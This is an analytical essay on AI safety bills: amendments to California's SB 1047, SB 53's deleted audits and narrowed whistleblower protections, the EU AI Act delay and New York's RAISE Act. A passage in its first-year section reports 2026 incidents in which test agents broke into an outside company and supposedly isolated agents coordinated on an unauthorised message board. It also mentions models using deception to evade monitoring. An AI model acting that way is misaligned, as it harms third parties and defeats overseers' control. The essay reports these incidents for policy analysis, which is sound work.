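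The final bill also kept its separate ban on releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that ban did not mention care. The careful developer with unclear results would still have had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. So the new standard probably would not have changed many release decisions, though it could have changed how much a developer promised in its protocol before training.

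The amendments also listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Comparing protocols rewards a company for doing better than its rivals, but it could also excuse a company for skipping a precaution that its rivals skip too. The bill guarded against this by making the factors "relevant but not conclusive". Courts already take a similar view of industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a weather warning and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible.

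### The regulator, the auditors and the public

According to the official digest reproduced by the legislation tracker Plural, the July bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to review each developer's yearly certificate of compliance and publish a summary of its findings. The division could also have charged fees to fund its work. CalChamber had complained that the division's purpose was ambiguous and that its tests might conflict with federal rules. Anthropic feared that an agency with such wide latitude could harm startups and independent developers as well as the largest companies.

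The August amendments abolished the division and moved three of its tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The supervising board stayed and grew from five members to nine, with more expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Anthropic had wanted the agency to be able only to raise the threshold, but legislators let the agency raise or lower it.

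The bill no longer required anyone to review the certificates. Developers would send them to the Attorney General, whose office could read them but had no duty to do so or to publish what it learned. This is a loss if one thinks liability should let the state judge protocols before harm occurs, and legislators could have avoided it by narrowing the division's mandate and keeping its yearly review. If the state should judge protocols only after harm, it has little need for an expert to read them.

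The bill originally required officers to sign the certificates under penalty of perjury. CalChamber said this demanded a certainty that was impracticable, if not impossible, to obtain. The complaint had some basis. Perjury requires a statement the speaker knows to be false, but California law treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true the same way. An officer who certified without qualification that a protocol was good enough might have been at risk after an honest mistake. Letting officers certify "to the best of my knowledge" would have fixed this. Legislators instead removed the perjury penalty altogether, so a deliberate liar would have faced only the existing law on false documents sent to public bodies. A senior officer still had to sign and explain how they had checked the facts.

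The final text no longer listed shutting down or deleting a model as remedies. Anthropic had called deletion extreme because it could destroy a very valuable asset, and suggested locking away a few secure copies instead. A court could still order "any other relief" it thought appropriate, which would include a shutdown. The final text therefore no longer steered judges towards an irreversible remedy, but they could still order one.

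Other amendments added protection. They required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports rather than only send them to the division. Auditors would also see whatever developers blacked out. Anthropic had asked for protocols to be published. Outside researchers could then have pointed out a weak plan before it failed, which partly makes up for the loss of a state reviewer.

The agency's rules for auditors became binding instead of advisory, and an auditor who lied in a report could face a civil penalty. The wrong paragraph number in the penalty clause would have done little damage, because the clause also penalised intentional violations of the other auditing rules, which would have covered a knowing lie.

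The July bill required audits from 2028, the date the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed in June. The final text also moved the start to 2026, a change the sponsor's overview does not mention. The binding rules were not due until January 2027, so auditors might have done the first year's work without them.

Classifying these changes requires two columns, because some are either weakening amendments or legitimate fixes depending on whether one accepts that developers should be free to design their protocols until harm occurs.

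| Change | If developers should be free until harm | If the state should judge protocols earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties only for harm or imminent risk | Overbroad fix | Pure weakening |
| "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | Clean fix | Necessary trade |
| Frontier Model Division abolished | Clean fix | Overbroad fix |
| Perjury removed | Overbroad fix | Overbroad fix |
| Shutdown and deletion no longer named | Clean fix | Clean fix |
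| Stricter and earlier audits | Adds protection, with some risk of needless rules | Adds protection |
| Protocols and audit reports published | Adds protection | Adds protection |

Removing perjury liability is too broad a change on both views. Penalties for lying are at least as necessary in a system that relies on developers to describe their own precautions honestly as in one that relies on inspectors.

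### Whom the amendments persuaded

The August amendments were also concessions made to get the bill passed, and they only partly won over Anthropic. In its letter to Newsom, the company judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It valued the requirement to have a protocol and be honest about it, the link between the protocol's quality and liability, and the incentive to invest in safety research. It still worried about injunctions and about auditors, who would have to assess whether a developer had taken reasonable care and might in effect set the standard themselves. Legislators had also kept several provisions it disliked, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which it had wanted to extend to 15 days.

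Anthropic acknowledged that if regulation relied on publication alone, companies could announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It concluded that some harder incentive was necessary and suggested stronger liability, private regulators or rules on insurance. It also expected detailed rules to make more sense once best practice was better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

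Two California Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on August 19 to urge the legislature not to pass the bill (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They said the bill's author had made "great improvements" and singled out public reporting. But they objected mainly that the science of testing AI was too immature to support such a law, that federal controls on laboratory materials would do more to stop biological weapons, and that developers would move open models to other states. They also wanted Congress to take the lead. Changing the enforcement clauses could not have met most of these objections.

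The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Tech Policy Press. The Senate had approved a stricter version in May with only one vote against. The concessions did not restore that earlier consensus, but they may still have won some votes, because opponents had campaigned against the bill all summer.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it chose which models to cover by their size and cost, while smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Lofgren commended the veto in a statement published by House Science Committee Democrats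 (2024) and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He did not object to penalties, injunctions or the standard of care. Judging by his stated reasons, legislators gave up the penalties in August without addressing any of his objections, though the changes might still have mattered to him for reasons he left out of the message.

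### Anthropic's position in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework written mainly for the US federal government. It would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator, who would have access to their most capable models and publish a review of their risk reports. A government agency could seek civil penalties from a developer that failed to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, even if no one was harmed. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue.

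The company also said that governments ultimately need a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. The options it listed included fines for releasing a model with inadequate safeguards, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects a violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Following the federal rules would not protect a developer from liability under other laws.

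In 2024, Anthropic asked California to drop its proposed agency and leave the content of protocols to developers. It now wanted an agency with power to act on outside evaluators' findings. Some of its other views had changed little. In July 2024 it had already supported enforcement against developers that failed to publish a protocol, and it still preferred 15 days for reporting incidents. It also suggested limiting the agency to a list of specific violations, so that officials could not penalise a company merely because they disagreed with the company's view of the risk.

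The framework appeared 22 months after Anthropic predicted that stricter rules might suit the industry in two to three years, so the change fits the company's earlier argument that regulation should tighten as knowledge improves. It is also consistent with self-interest, since a company that already pays for extensive testing gains when its competitors must do the same. Neither explanation shows whether California should have kept its penalties in 2024. But the framework weakens the claim that such penalties must wait until best practice is settled, because Anthropic recommended them while still describing the field as young.

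## Judging the removal or postponement of a duty

When legislators delete a duty, they leave no new wording to compare with the old, so a reviewer can instead ask four questions about the deleted text.

1. What did the duty do in a concrete case?
2. Does anything left in the bill do the same?
3. Was the duty impossible to carry out, or only unwelcome?
4. Could legislators have postponed or narrowed it?

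Deleting a duty that duplicates another fixes the bill without weakening it. If companies cannot carry out a duty yet but could in a few years, postponing it is enough, and deleting it goes further than necessary. If companies merely disliked the duty, deleting it only weakens the bill.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a small bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0. Governor Newsom had convened a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047, and on June 17 they published a report that recommended a "trust, but verify" approach to AI companies. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would also require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report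 serious incidents.

An Assembly committee strengthened SB 53 on July 16. The staff analysis for that day's hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), explains that outside auditors would check every year whether developers were following their own protocols. The audits would start in 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The staff cited New York's RAISE Act as a precedent, apparently unaware that New York's lawmakers had removed the audit requirement before passing the act.

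The bill still had its audit section in late August, according to the outline in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but the section was gone by early September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among about a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns" in its analysis for a second hearing on September 11. The table compares the main changes.

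| Subject | Summer text | Text that became law | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Pure weakening |
| AI help with cyberattacks | A catastrophic risk if the possible harm was large enough | A catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Overbroad fix |
| Theft of a model | Developer reports any unauthorised access to the model's weights | Developer reports it only if someone is hurt or killed | Overbroad fix |
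| Loss of control of a model | Developer reports injuries and damage to property | Developer reports injuries and deaths only | Overbroad fix |
| Risks from models in internal use | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends confidential summaries to the state | Overbroad fix |
| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith | Necessary trade |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Overbroad fix |
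| Contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Protected as whistleblowers | Not protected | Pure weakening |
| Employees outside safety roles | Protected if they report a catastrophic risk | Protected only if they report a violation of law | Overbroad fix |

Several of the overbroad fixes correct a real fault. The summer wording on theft would have covered an engineer who, without permission, opened a file of a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Legislators could have limited the duty to cases where someone copied or altered the weights. Companies also complained that a paperwork error could bring a huge fine. Legislators could have solved this by lowering the maximum fine for paperwork errors alone.

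The cyberattack change may be one of the largest cuts, though the committee described it only as part of "narrowing and refining various definitions". The summer text's definition included a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. Under the final text, if a criminal directs a model to shut down a hospital network, the risk falls outside the definition however many people die. Legislators could have excluded trivial help by requiring "expert-level assistance", the phrase the bill already used for weapons.

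Some September changes added protection. They redefined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from more than 100. They also required developers below the new revenue threshold of $500 million to publish basic facts about their models, and larger ones to review their safety frameworks every year.

The Senate accepted the amended bill 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

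### The missing audits

SB 53 sets no safety standards, but it requires a large developer to take the precautions it chooses for itself. Suppose a developer promises that biologists will test each new model before release. A reader of its framework can't tell whether the biologists ran all of the tests, some of them or none, whereas an auditor could have gone in and checked.

Other provisions do part of what the audits would have done. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by disclosing that none did. The Attorney General can penalise a developer for breaking a promise in its framework or lying about it, but only if someone detects the violation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that detection would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The loss of the audits is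 more serious because legislators cut protection for insiders at the same time.

The shortage of auditors was a real obstacle in 2025, but the committee had already dealt with it by setting the start date at 2030, so deleting the duty solved nothing further. Legislators could also have let a state agency postpone the audits if it found too few qualified firms.

No one gave a reason for the deletion at the September hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener described the other main changes and called the bill "very light touch", but did not mention audits. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, did not mention them either. He attributed the final amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and others over "good faith concerns".

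Those who removed the audit duty could reasonably have argued that, with no agreed standards for AI audits, a cheap auditor might approve a worthless framework and leave the public falsely reassured. But the bill required auditors only to check whether the company had done what it promised. Outside accountants already check whether companies follow written procedures for matters such as data security. AI audits would need more technical judgement, which is a reason to start late and write careful rules. A defender could also say that deleting a duty five years away did little harm, since a later legislature could put it back. That is true, but without a start date in law, firms have less reason to hire and train auditors.

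### Do later laws show that audits were workable?

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, two years earlier than California would have required them. California's AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, creates a register of AI auditors. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that added audits to SB 53.

Neither law shows that companies could have found good auditors in 2025. A register may help the public identify auditors, but it does not train them, and lawmakers wanted one, which suggests that the profession was still immature. The Illinois law shows that legislators expect audits to be possible in 2028, but this can't be confirmed until the first audits are done.

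But SB 53 never required audits in 2025. Its legislators had to judge whether audits would be workable by 2030, and the Illinois date is evidence that 2030 was a cautious estimate. That holds even if audits became workable only because AI companies, evaluators and lawmakers learned a great deal in 2026. The later laws therefore support the committee's decision to wait, and they weaken the case for deleting the duty. If the first Illinois audits are empty formalities, opponents of California's duty will have a better argument than any they made in public in 2025.

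### Who may blow the whistle

Winshell (2025) reported on the September changes for the nonprofit San Francisco Public Press in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. He found that amendments between September 2 and 5 replaced dozens of lines and cut freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and most ordinary staff from the protections. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, had supported early drafts and told him they were disappointed with the result.

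The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of the enacted text, is the best check on his findings. It confirms the main one but contradicts some of the details.

| Claim in the Public Press article | Enacted law | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors lost their protection | The law protects only employees | Right |
| Only employees in safety roles qualify | Only they may report a catastrophic risk, but any employee may report a violation of the law | Half right |
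| The law does not protect warnings before harm occurs | A safety employee may report a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk" | Wrong for the largest risks |
| A whistleblower must be able to prove how much damage would follow | The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" | Overstated |
| The final version weakened the bill by letting companies redact trade secrets | The July 8 text already let them | Wrong about the change |
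| A whistleblower cannot sue over a fall in share value, because it is not "loss of property" | That clause only limits what counts as a catastrophe | Wrong |

The mistake about harm comes from confusing the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk". Most kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already been hurt, and that term determines what a company must report and which employees count as safety staff. But a safety employee may report a violation of the law or a danger from a catastrophic risk, and a risk exists before the harm does. Wiener told the newspaper he thought the law protected people before or after harm, which is correct for catastrophic risks.

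The critics are right that the threshold is high. An engineer who fears that a model could kill 40 people has no protection under the catastrophic-risk clause. The summer text covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final text covers only a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a model could therefore threaten hundreds of people at different times without creating a reportable catastrophic risk. It also expects people to be less willing to come forward because such harms are hard to estimate.

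Nobody yet knows who counts as a safety employee. The law covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which might mean a handful of people on one team or everyone who works on information security. Employees will have to guess whether they are covered before they speak up, and a court may not settle the question until a company has punished someone.

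Wiener said after the bill passed that he could not recall the reasons for the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. But Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the Public Press that protecting too many people would let some abuse the law, and that companies feared for their trade secrets and did not want whistleblowers to drag them "in public or in private".

This reason supports some limit, but not the one legislators chose. The July text protected disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people within the company who could deal with the problem, but not to newspapers. The final text also exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. That exemption directly addresses the worry about secrets and would have worked equally well for a larger group of people.

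Legislators had even less reason to exclude contractors. The July text of SB 53 covered only outside organisations whose work related to catastrophic risk, and their employees, whereas the June 2024 version of SB 1047 extended to food vendors. The September amendment to SB 53 removed them, including the specialists that developers hire to attack a model and look for dangerous behaviour. California's general whistleblower law does not protect these contractors either.

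The Assembly floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes a joint letter from CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which argued that existing law was enough and that whistleblower protection should be tied to illegal acts so that everyone would know where the line was. That clarity is a real advantage, but AI companies can create new dangers without breaking any law, which is why the governor's experts had suggested that lawmakers consider broader protection. The final text gives that broader protection only to safety staff.

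A protected employee may also get less help than the law seems to promise. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue for damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the remedies are so ambiguous that employees will have to fight expensive court cases to find out what they can recover.

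### What the first year shows

Companies have published frameworks under SB 53, including Anthropic in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety policies, so this changed little, except that companies now face penalties for ignoring them.

An early dispute showed what an auditor might have contributed. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said it had complied with the law. The disagreement was partly about an ambiguous sentence in the framework. An auditor with access to the company's records could have reported what OpenAI had done and whether the sentence was clear enough to enforce.

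The public has learned little from the state's incident reports so far. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to give the legislature its first summary until January 2027. That summary will be anonymous. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months, which could mean companies complied, the state was slow, or nobody told the Attorney General about violations.

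AI laboratories had several serious incidents in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its August report "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in after exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. Also in July, Anadolu Agency reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" that a malicious software package from one of Anthropic's models had run on 15 systems.

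Developers probably did not have to report either incident under SB 53. Public accounts mention no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only one reporting category could apply. Under it, developers must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against them to evade their controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The secret message board might qualify. The law exempts tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exemption probably would not apply. OpenAI could still argue that its agents broke through a barrier without deceiving anyone, or that the break-in did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

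The summer text would have left much less to argue about. It covered any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and a company that has to investigate and repair a break-in has a good case that it suffered such damage. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives July 20 as the day the company found that its agents were probably responsible. A 15-day deadline would have required a report to the state by August 4, about three weeks before OpenAI published its full account. Both companies eventually disclosed what had happened, so the public's main loss was time. Without the summer wording, a company that preferred to keep quiet about a similar incident would have a fair legal argument for doing so.

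Even a clear duty might not have applied to both companies. In January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. But Anthropic published a framework, which suggests that it expected the law to cover it.

### The EU's delay

Postponing a duty removes protection for as long as the delay lasts. The EU AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or control safety features in machinery. Detailed duties for their makers and users were due to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

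The reason was missing technical standards. The act requires, for example, "appropriate" accuracy and human oversight, and European standards bodies were supposed to spell out what that means. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have complied. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline. Without the standards, a small firm that makes hiring software would have had to guess what regulators wanted, perhaps at great expense.

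The lack of technical standards is a real obstacle to only some of the duties. An employer does not need a standard to tell its workers that it is about to use a high-risk system on them, and a public authority does not need one to assess how a system might affect people's rights. The Omnibus postponed these duties along with the rest, so the delay is an overbroad fix.

The delay also has a permanent effect, because the act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells hiring software in 2027 can therefore avoid the duties for years by not making significant design changes. Legislators could have limited this by keeping the original cut-off date for the exemption.

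Critics of delay also worry that it makes repeal more likely, because opponents get more time to organise and no one has yet seen the duty work. Colorado postponed its AI act and then replaced it, though business complaints had begun before the delay and may explain both decisions. But a law that starts before anyone can follow it may provoke a backlash. The invented figures below show how these risks compare. They assume that a duty provides one unit of protection a year for ten years, that it works half as well until standards arrive 16 months after the original date, and that a repealed duty protects nobody.

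| Choice | Protection if the duty survives | Chance that it survives | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start on time, without standards | 9.3 | 95% | 8.9 |
| Start 16 months late, with standards | 8.7 | 95% | 8.2 |
| Start late, and the delay encourages repeal | 8.7 | 80% | 6.9 |
| Start on time, and confusion leads to repeal | 9.3 | 75% | 7.0 |

On these assumptions, the delay increases protection only if a confused start would endanger the law more than the delay would. A delay that reduces protection might still be worthwhile if the wasted effort it saves companies outweighs the lost protection.

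A delay is easiest to defend when legislators name the obstacle, set a realistic date for removing it, and postpone only the duties it blocks. California's original plan for audits meets this test, although the Illinois date suggests that 2030 may have been later than necessary. An open-ended delay fails it because companies have no date to prepare for and officials have no deadline. Repeated delays for the same reason are nearly as bad, because companies learn to expect more.

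The Omnibus does well to set fixed dates. The Commission had proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. That would have let the duties begin sooner if the standards arrived early, but companies could not have known when. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. The act already lets the Commission write its own technical specifications if the standards are late again, so missing standards would be a weak reason for a second delay.

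## Comparing a bill with a text that replaces it

In December 2025, Governor Hochul of New York proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53. A redline helps little here because it shows one text deleted and another added. A duty that seems to be gone may reappear under a different name several pages later, and a familiar heading may now cover a much smaller duty.

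A *balance sheet* compares what the two texts do, with one row for each function of a safety law: whom the law covers, what they must do, who checks, how fast they must report incidents, what penalties they face for a breach, and who can tighten the rules later. The reviewer fills in each row from both texts and records what the public gains or loses. The rows stay separate because a faster report and a smaller fine have no common unit, so anyone who wants a single total has to say how much each row counts.

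### Three versions of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* describes Governor Hochul's December proposal, based on accounts from two unnamed people who had seen it. In March 2026, Hochul signed the chapter amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals the June text and substitutes a new one.

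| Function | June 2025 | December proposal | March 2026 | Change from June to March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in December, with lighter duties for smaller developers | Mostly a loss |
| What they must do | Publish a safety protocol and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and test results | Publish and follow a framework, publish test summaries, disclose owners | Loses the release ban, gains disclosure |
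| Who checks | Homeland security division, attorney general | Attorney general | New office in the financial regulator, attorney general | Gain |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | Same basic deadline, fewer incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Loss |
| Who can tighten the rules | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature and, for reporting and publication, the new office | Gain |

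The December column is the least certain. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* cites a person who said the proposal dropped incident reporting altogether. Lapowsky's sources said it required reports only after harm had occurred. Their account is more plausible, because both outlets describe the proposal as a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, which requires incident reports. A copy would also have included California's 15-day deadline.

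The comparison also depends on which version a reviewer treats as the original. Cooley lists annual outside audits and a section on whistleblowers among the provisions that the amendments removed. But MultiState reported that the audits were removed before the legislature voted, and IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* describes the text that passed as requiring annual safety reviews, with no mention of auditors. Cooley seems to have compared the final act with a version earlier than the one that passed, so its claim about whistleblowers needs checking too. The final act has no whistleblower protections of its own, regardless of when that section was removed. California's SB 53 has some, so copying it would have given whistleblowers in New York more protection.

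### A laboratory with no customers

The new revenue threshold changes which companies have the main duties. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, spends $2 billion of it on research and training, and sells nothing. It would have needed a safety protocol under the June text, but it needs no framework under the March text. It must still publish basic facts about each model it deploys, report incidents within 72 hours, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, so the start-up could ignore the reporting deadline without facing the act's fines. The attorney general would have to use another law against it.

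The June text already spared small companies, which is what supporters of a revenue threshold want. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, answered warnings about 9,000 start-ups by pointing out that none of them would have had to do anything. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework has a better threshold. It would cover developers of very large models that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would cover a laboratory that spends heavily before it has customers.

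The March text widens coverage in one way, by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever they cost. Developers therefore can't drop out of coverage when computing prices fall, as they could under SB 1047. The total also includes operations used in fine-tuning.

The replacement text also narrows coverage by dropping *knowledge distillation*, which means using a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model can match the larger one while using far fewer than 10^26 operations. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said, referring to companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly trained models this way. The June definition did have a weakness, since it depended on whether the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety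 and Education Act*. Naming the tests on which the two models had to match would have fixed that, so deleting the whole clause was overbroad.

### Testing the complaint about specificity

Hochul had objected that the June text was not specific enough. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her as saying she had agreed "certain clarifications" with the legislature, including standardised criteria for safety frameworks.

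The complaint has some force against the June ban on releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Suppose tests show that a model gives a novice some help with making a toxin, and the developer's biologists disagree about how much. The developer can't be sure whether it may release the model. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* argues that the wording gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what was unreasonable. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the ban as applying when the developer itself judges the risk unreasonable. If professional readers disagree about who decides, a company's lawyers may too. In a lawsuit, a judge or jury would decide what is reasonable, as they routinely do in negligence cases, but a developer wants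 to know before it releases the model.

A smaller change would have provided more certainty. Legislators could have listed the factors that make a risk unreasonable, as the final SB 1047 did for reasonable care. They could also have told the new state office to publish rules on the subject. Instead, they deleted the ban, which makes this an overbroad fix and the largest loss on the sheet.

Part of the ban survives indirectly. A large developer must now comply with its own framework, so if it promises to withhold any model that crosses some danger threshold, releasing one breaks the law. But the developer chooses the threshold and can change it. The act gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a developer could loosen its framework and release the model the next day, before disclosing the change.

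Hochul's complaint is stronger against the old safety protocol. According to Cooley, the June text required the protocol to cover cybersecurity, testing, protections against critical harm and the senior staff responsible. The March text lists ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside evaluators and the risks of models that a company uses only internally. A reader can check a developer's framework against that list and see what is missing, so the new text is clearer and more protective. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, but it still sets no standard of quality, so a detailed description of poor practice would comply.

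The definition of a catastrophe changed in much the same way as SB 53's had. The threshold fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50, but the harm must now come from a single incident.

The replacement has a drafting fault of its own. One penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but the act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The drafters presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and a clean fix would use that wording.

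### Seventy-two hours and fifteen days

Industry groups pushed hard for a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but Berman and Oberfield record that the groups failed to get it. If OpenAI's July 2026 incident at Hugging Face was reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen 12 days before California's 15-day deadline.

Under New York's act, the reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its own determination. The act also lets developers file amended reports, which addresses the common objection that early reports filed under short deadlines contain mistakes.

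But a reporting deadline matters only if something triggers it. Lapowsky writes that the June text required a report once a developer had "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of harm. The March text copies California's narrower list of critical safety incidents, so the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured.

| Text | Ordinary deadline | Deadline if life is in imminent danger | Theft of weights, nobody hurt yet |
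|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours | No report |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 72 hours | None | Report if the evidence shows a higher risk |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | 72 hours | 24 hours | No report |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours | 24 hours | Report |

The 24-hour rule doesn't close this gap, because it applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If thieves copy a model that can help design a pathogen, the theft is not a critical safety incident until it has hurt somebody, so neither deadline starts before then. The 72-hour deadline remains, but it no longer covers many of the reports it was meant to speed up. Federal rules could also replace the 72-hour deadline, because the office may accept reports under a federal standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter.

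### Fines, the new office and the problem of weights

For the smallest company that counts as large, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from 2% of a year's revenue to 0.2%. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it fell from 0.05% to 0.005%, and neither amount would hurt much. Part of the reduction follows from removing the release ban, which would probably have covered the worst violations. But hiding a fatal incident is still a grave offence. The act already ties each fine to the severity of the violation, so the tenfold cut wasn't needed to protect a company that files late by mistake.

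The main gain is the new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which Cooley notes has experience with cyber incident reports. The office charges large developers for its running costs, reviews their incident reports and receives summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models in internal use. It can pass reports to the attorney general and must publish a yearly report from 2028. Large developers must also file a statement every two years naming their owners and contacts.

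The office may write rules to implement the act and "may consider" further requirements on reporting and publication. It could perhaps use this power to learn about thefts of model weights before anyone is hurt, but it could not restore the release ban, because a power to ask for information doesn't let it forbid a product.

Suppose a reviewer scores each row of the sheet from −2 to +2 and gives coverage −1, duties −2, checking +1, reporting −1, penalties −1 and later rules +2. If every row counts equally, the total is −2. A second reviewer gives the same scores but counts later rules three times, because they think any AI rule written today will soon be out of date, and gets +2. The reviewers disagree only about how much a future regulator will matter, but readers could not tell that if each reviewer reported only "weaker" or "stronger".

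With equal weights, the March act protects less than the June text. It protects more than the December proposal because it has a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and an office that can write rules. The June text would have taken effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, but the amendments delayed that to January 1, 2027.

### The case for matching California

Companies that already comply with SB 53 save money if New York uses the same terms, form of framework and definition of catastrophe. The public loses nothing from that, and may gain if staff spend the time saved on safety work. This is a good argument for copying much of California's text.

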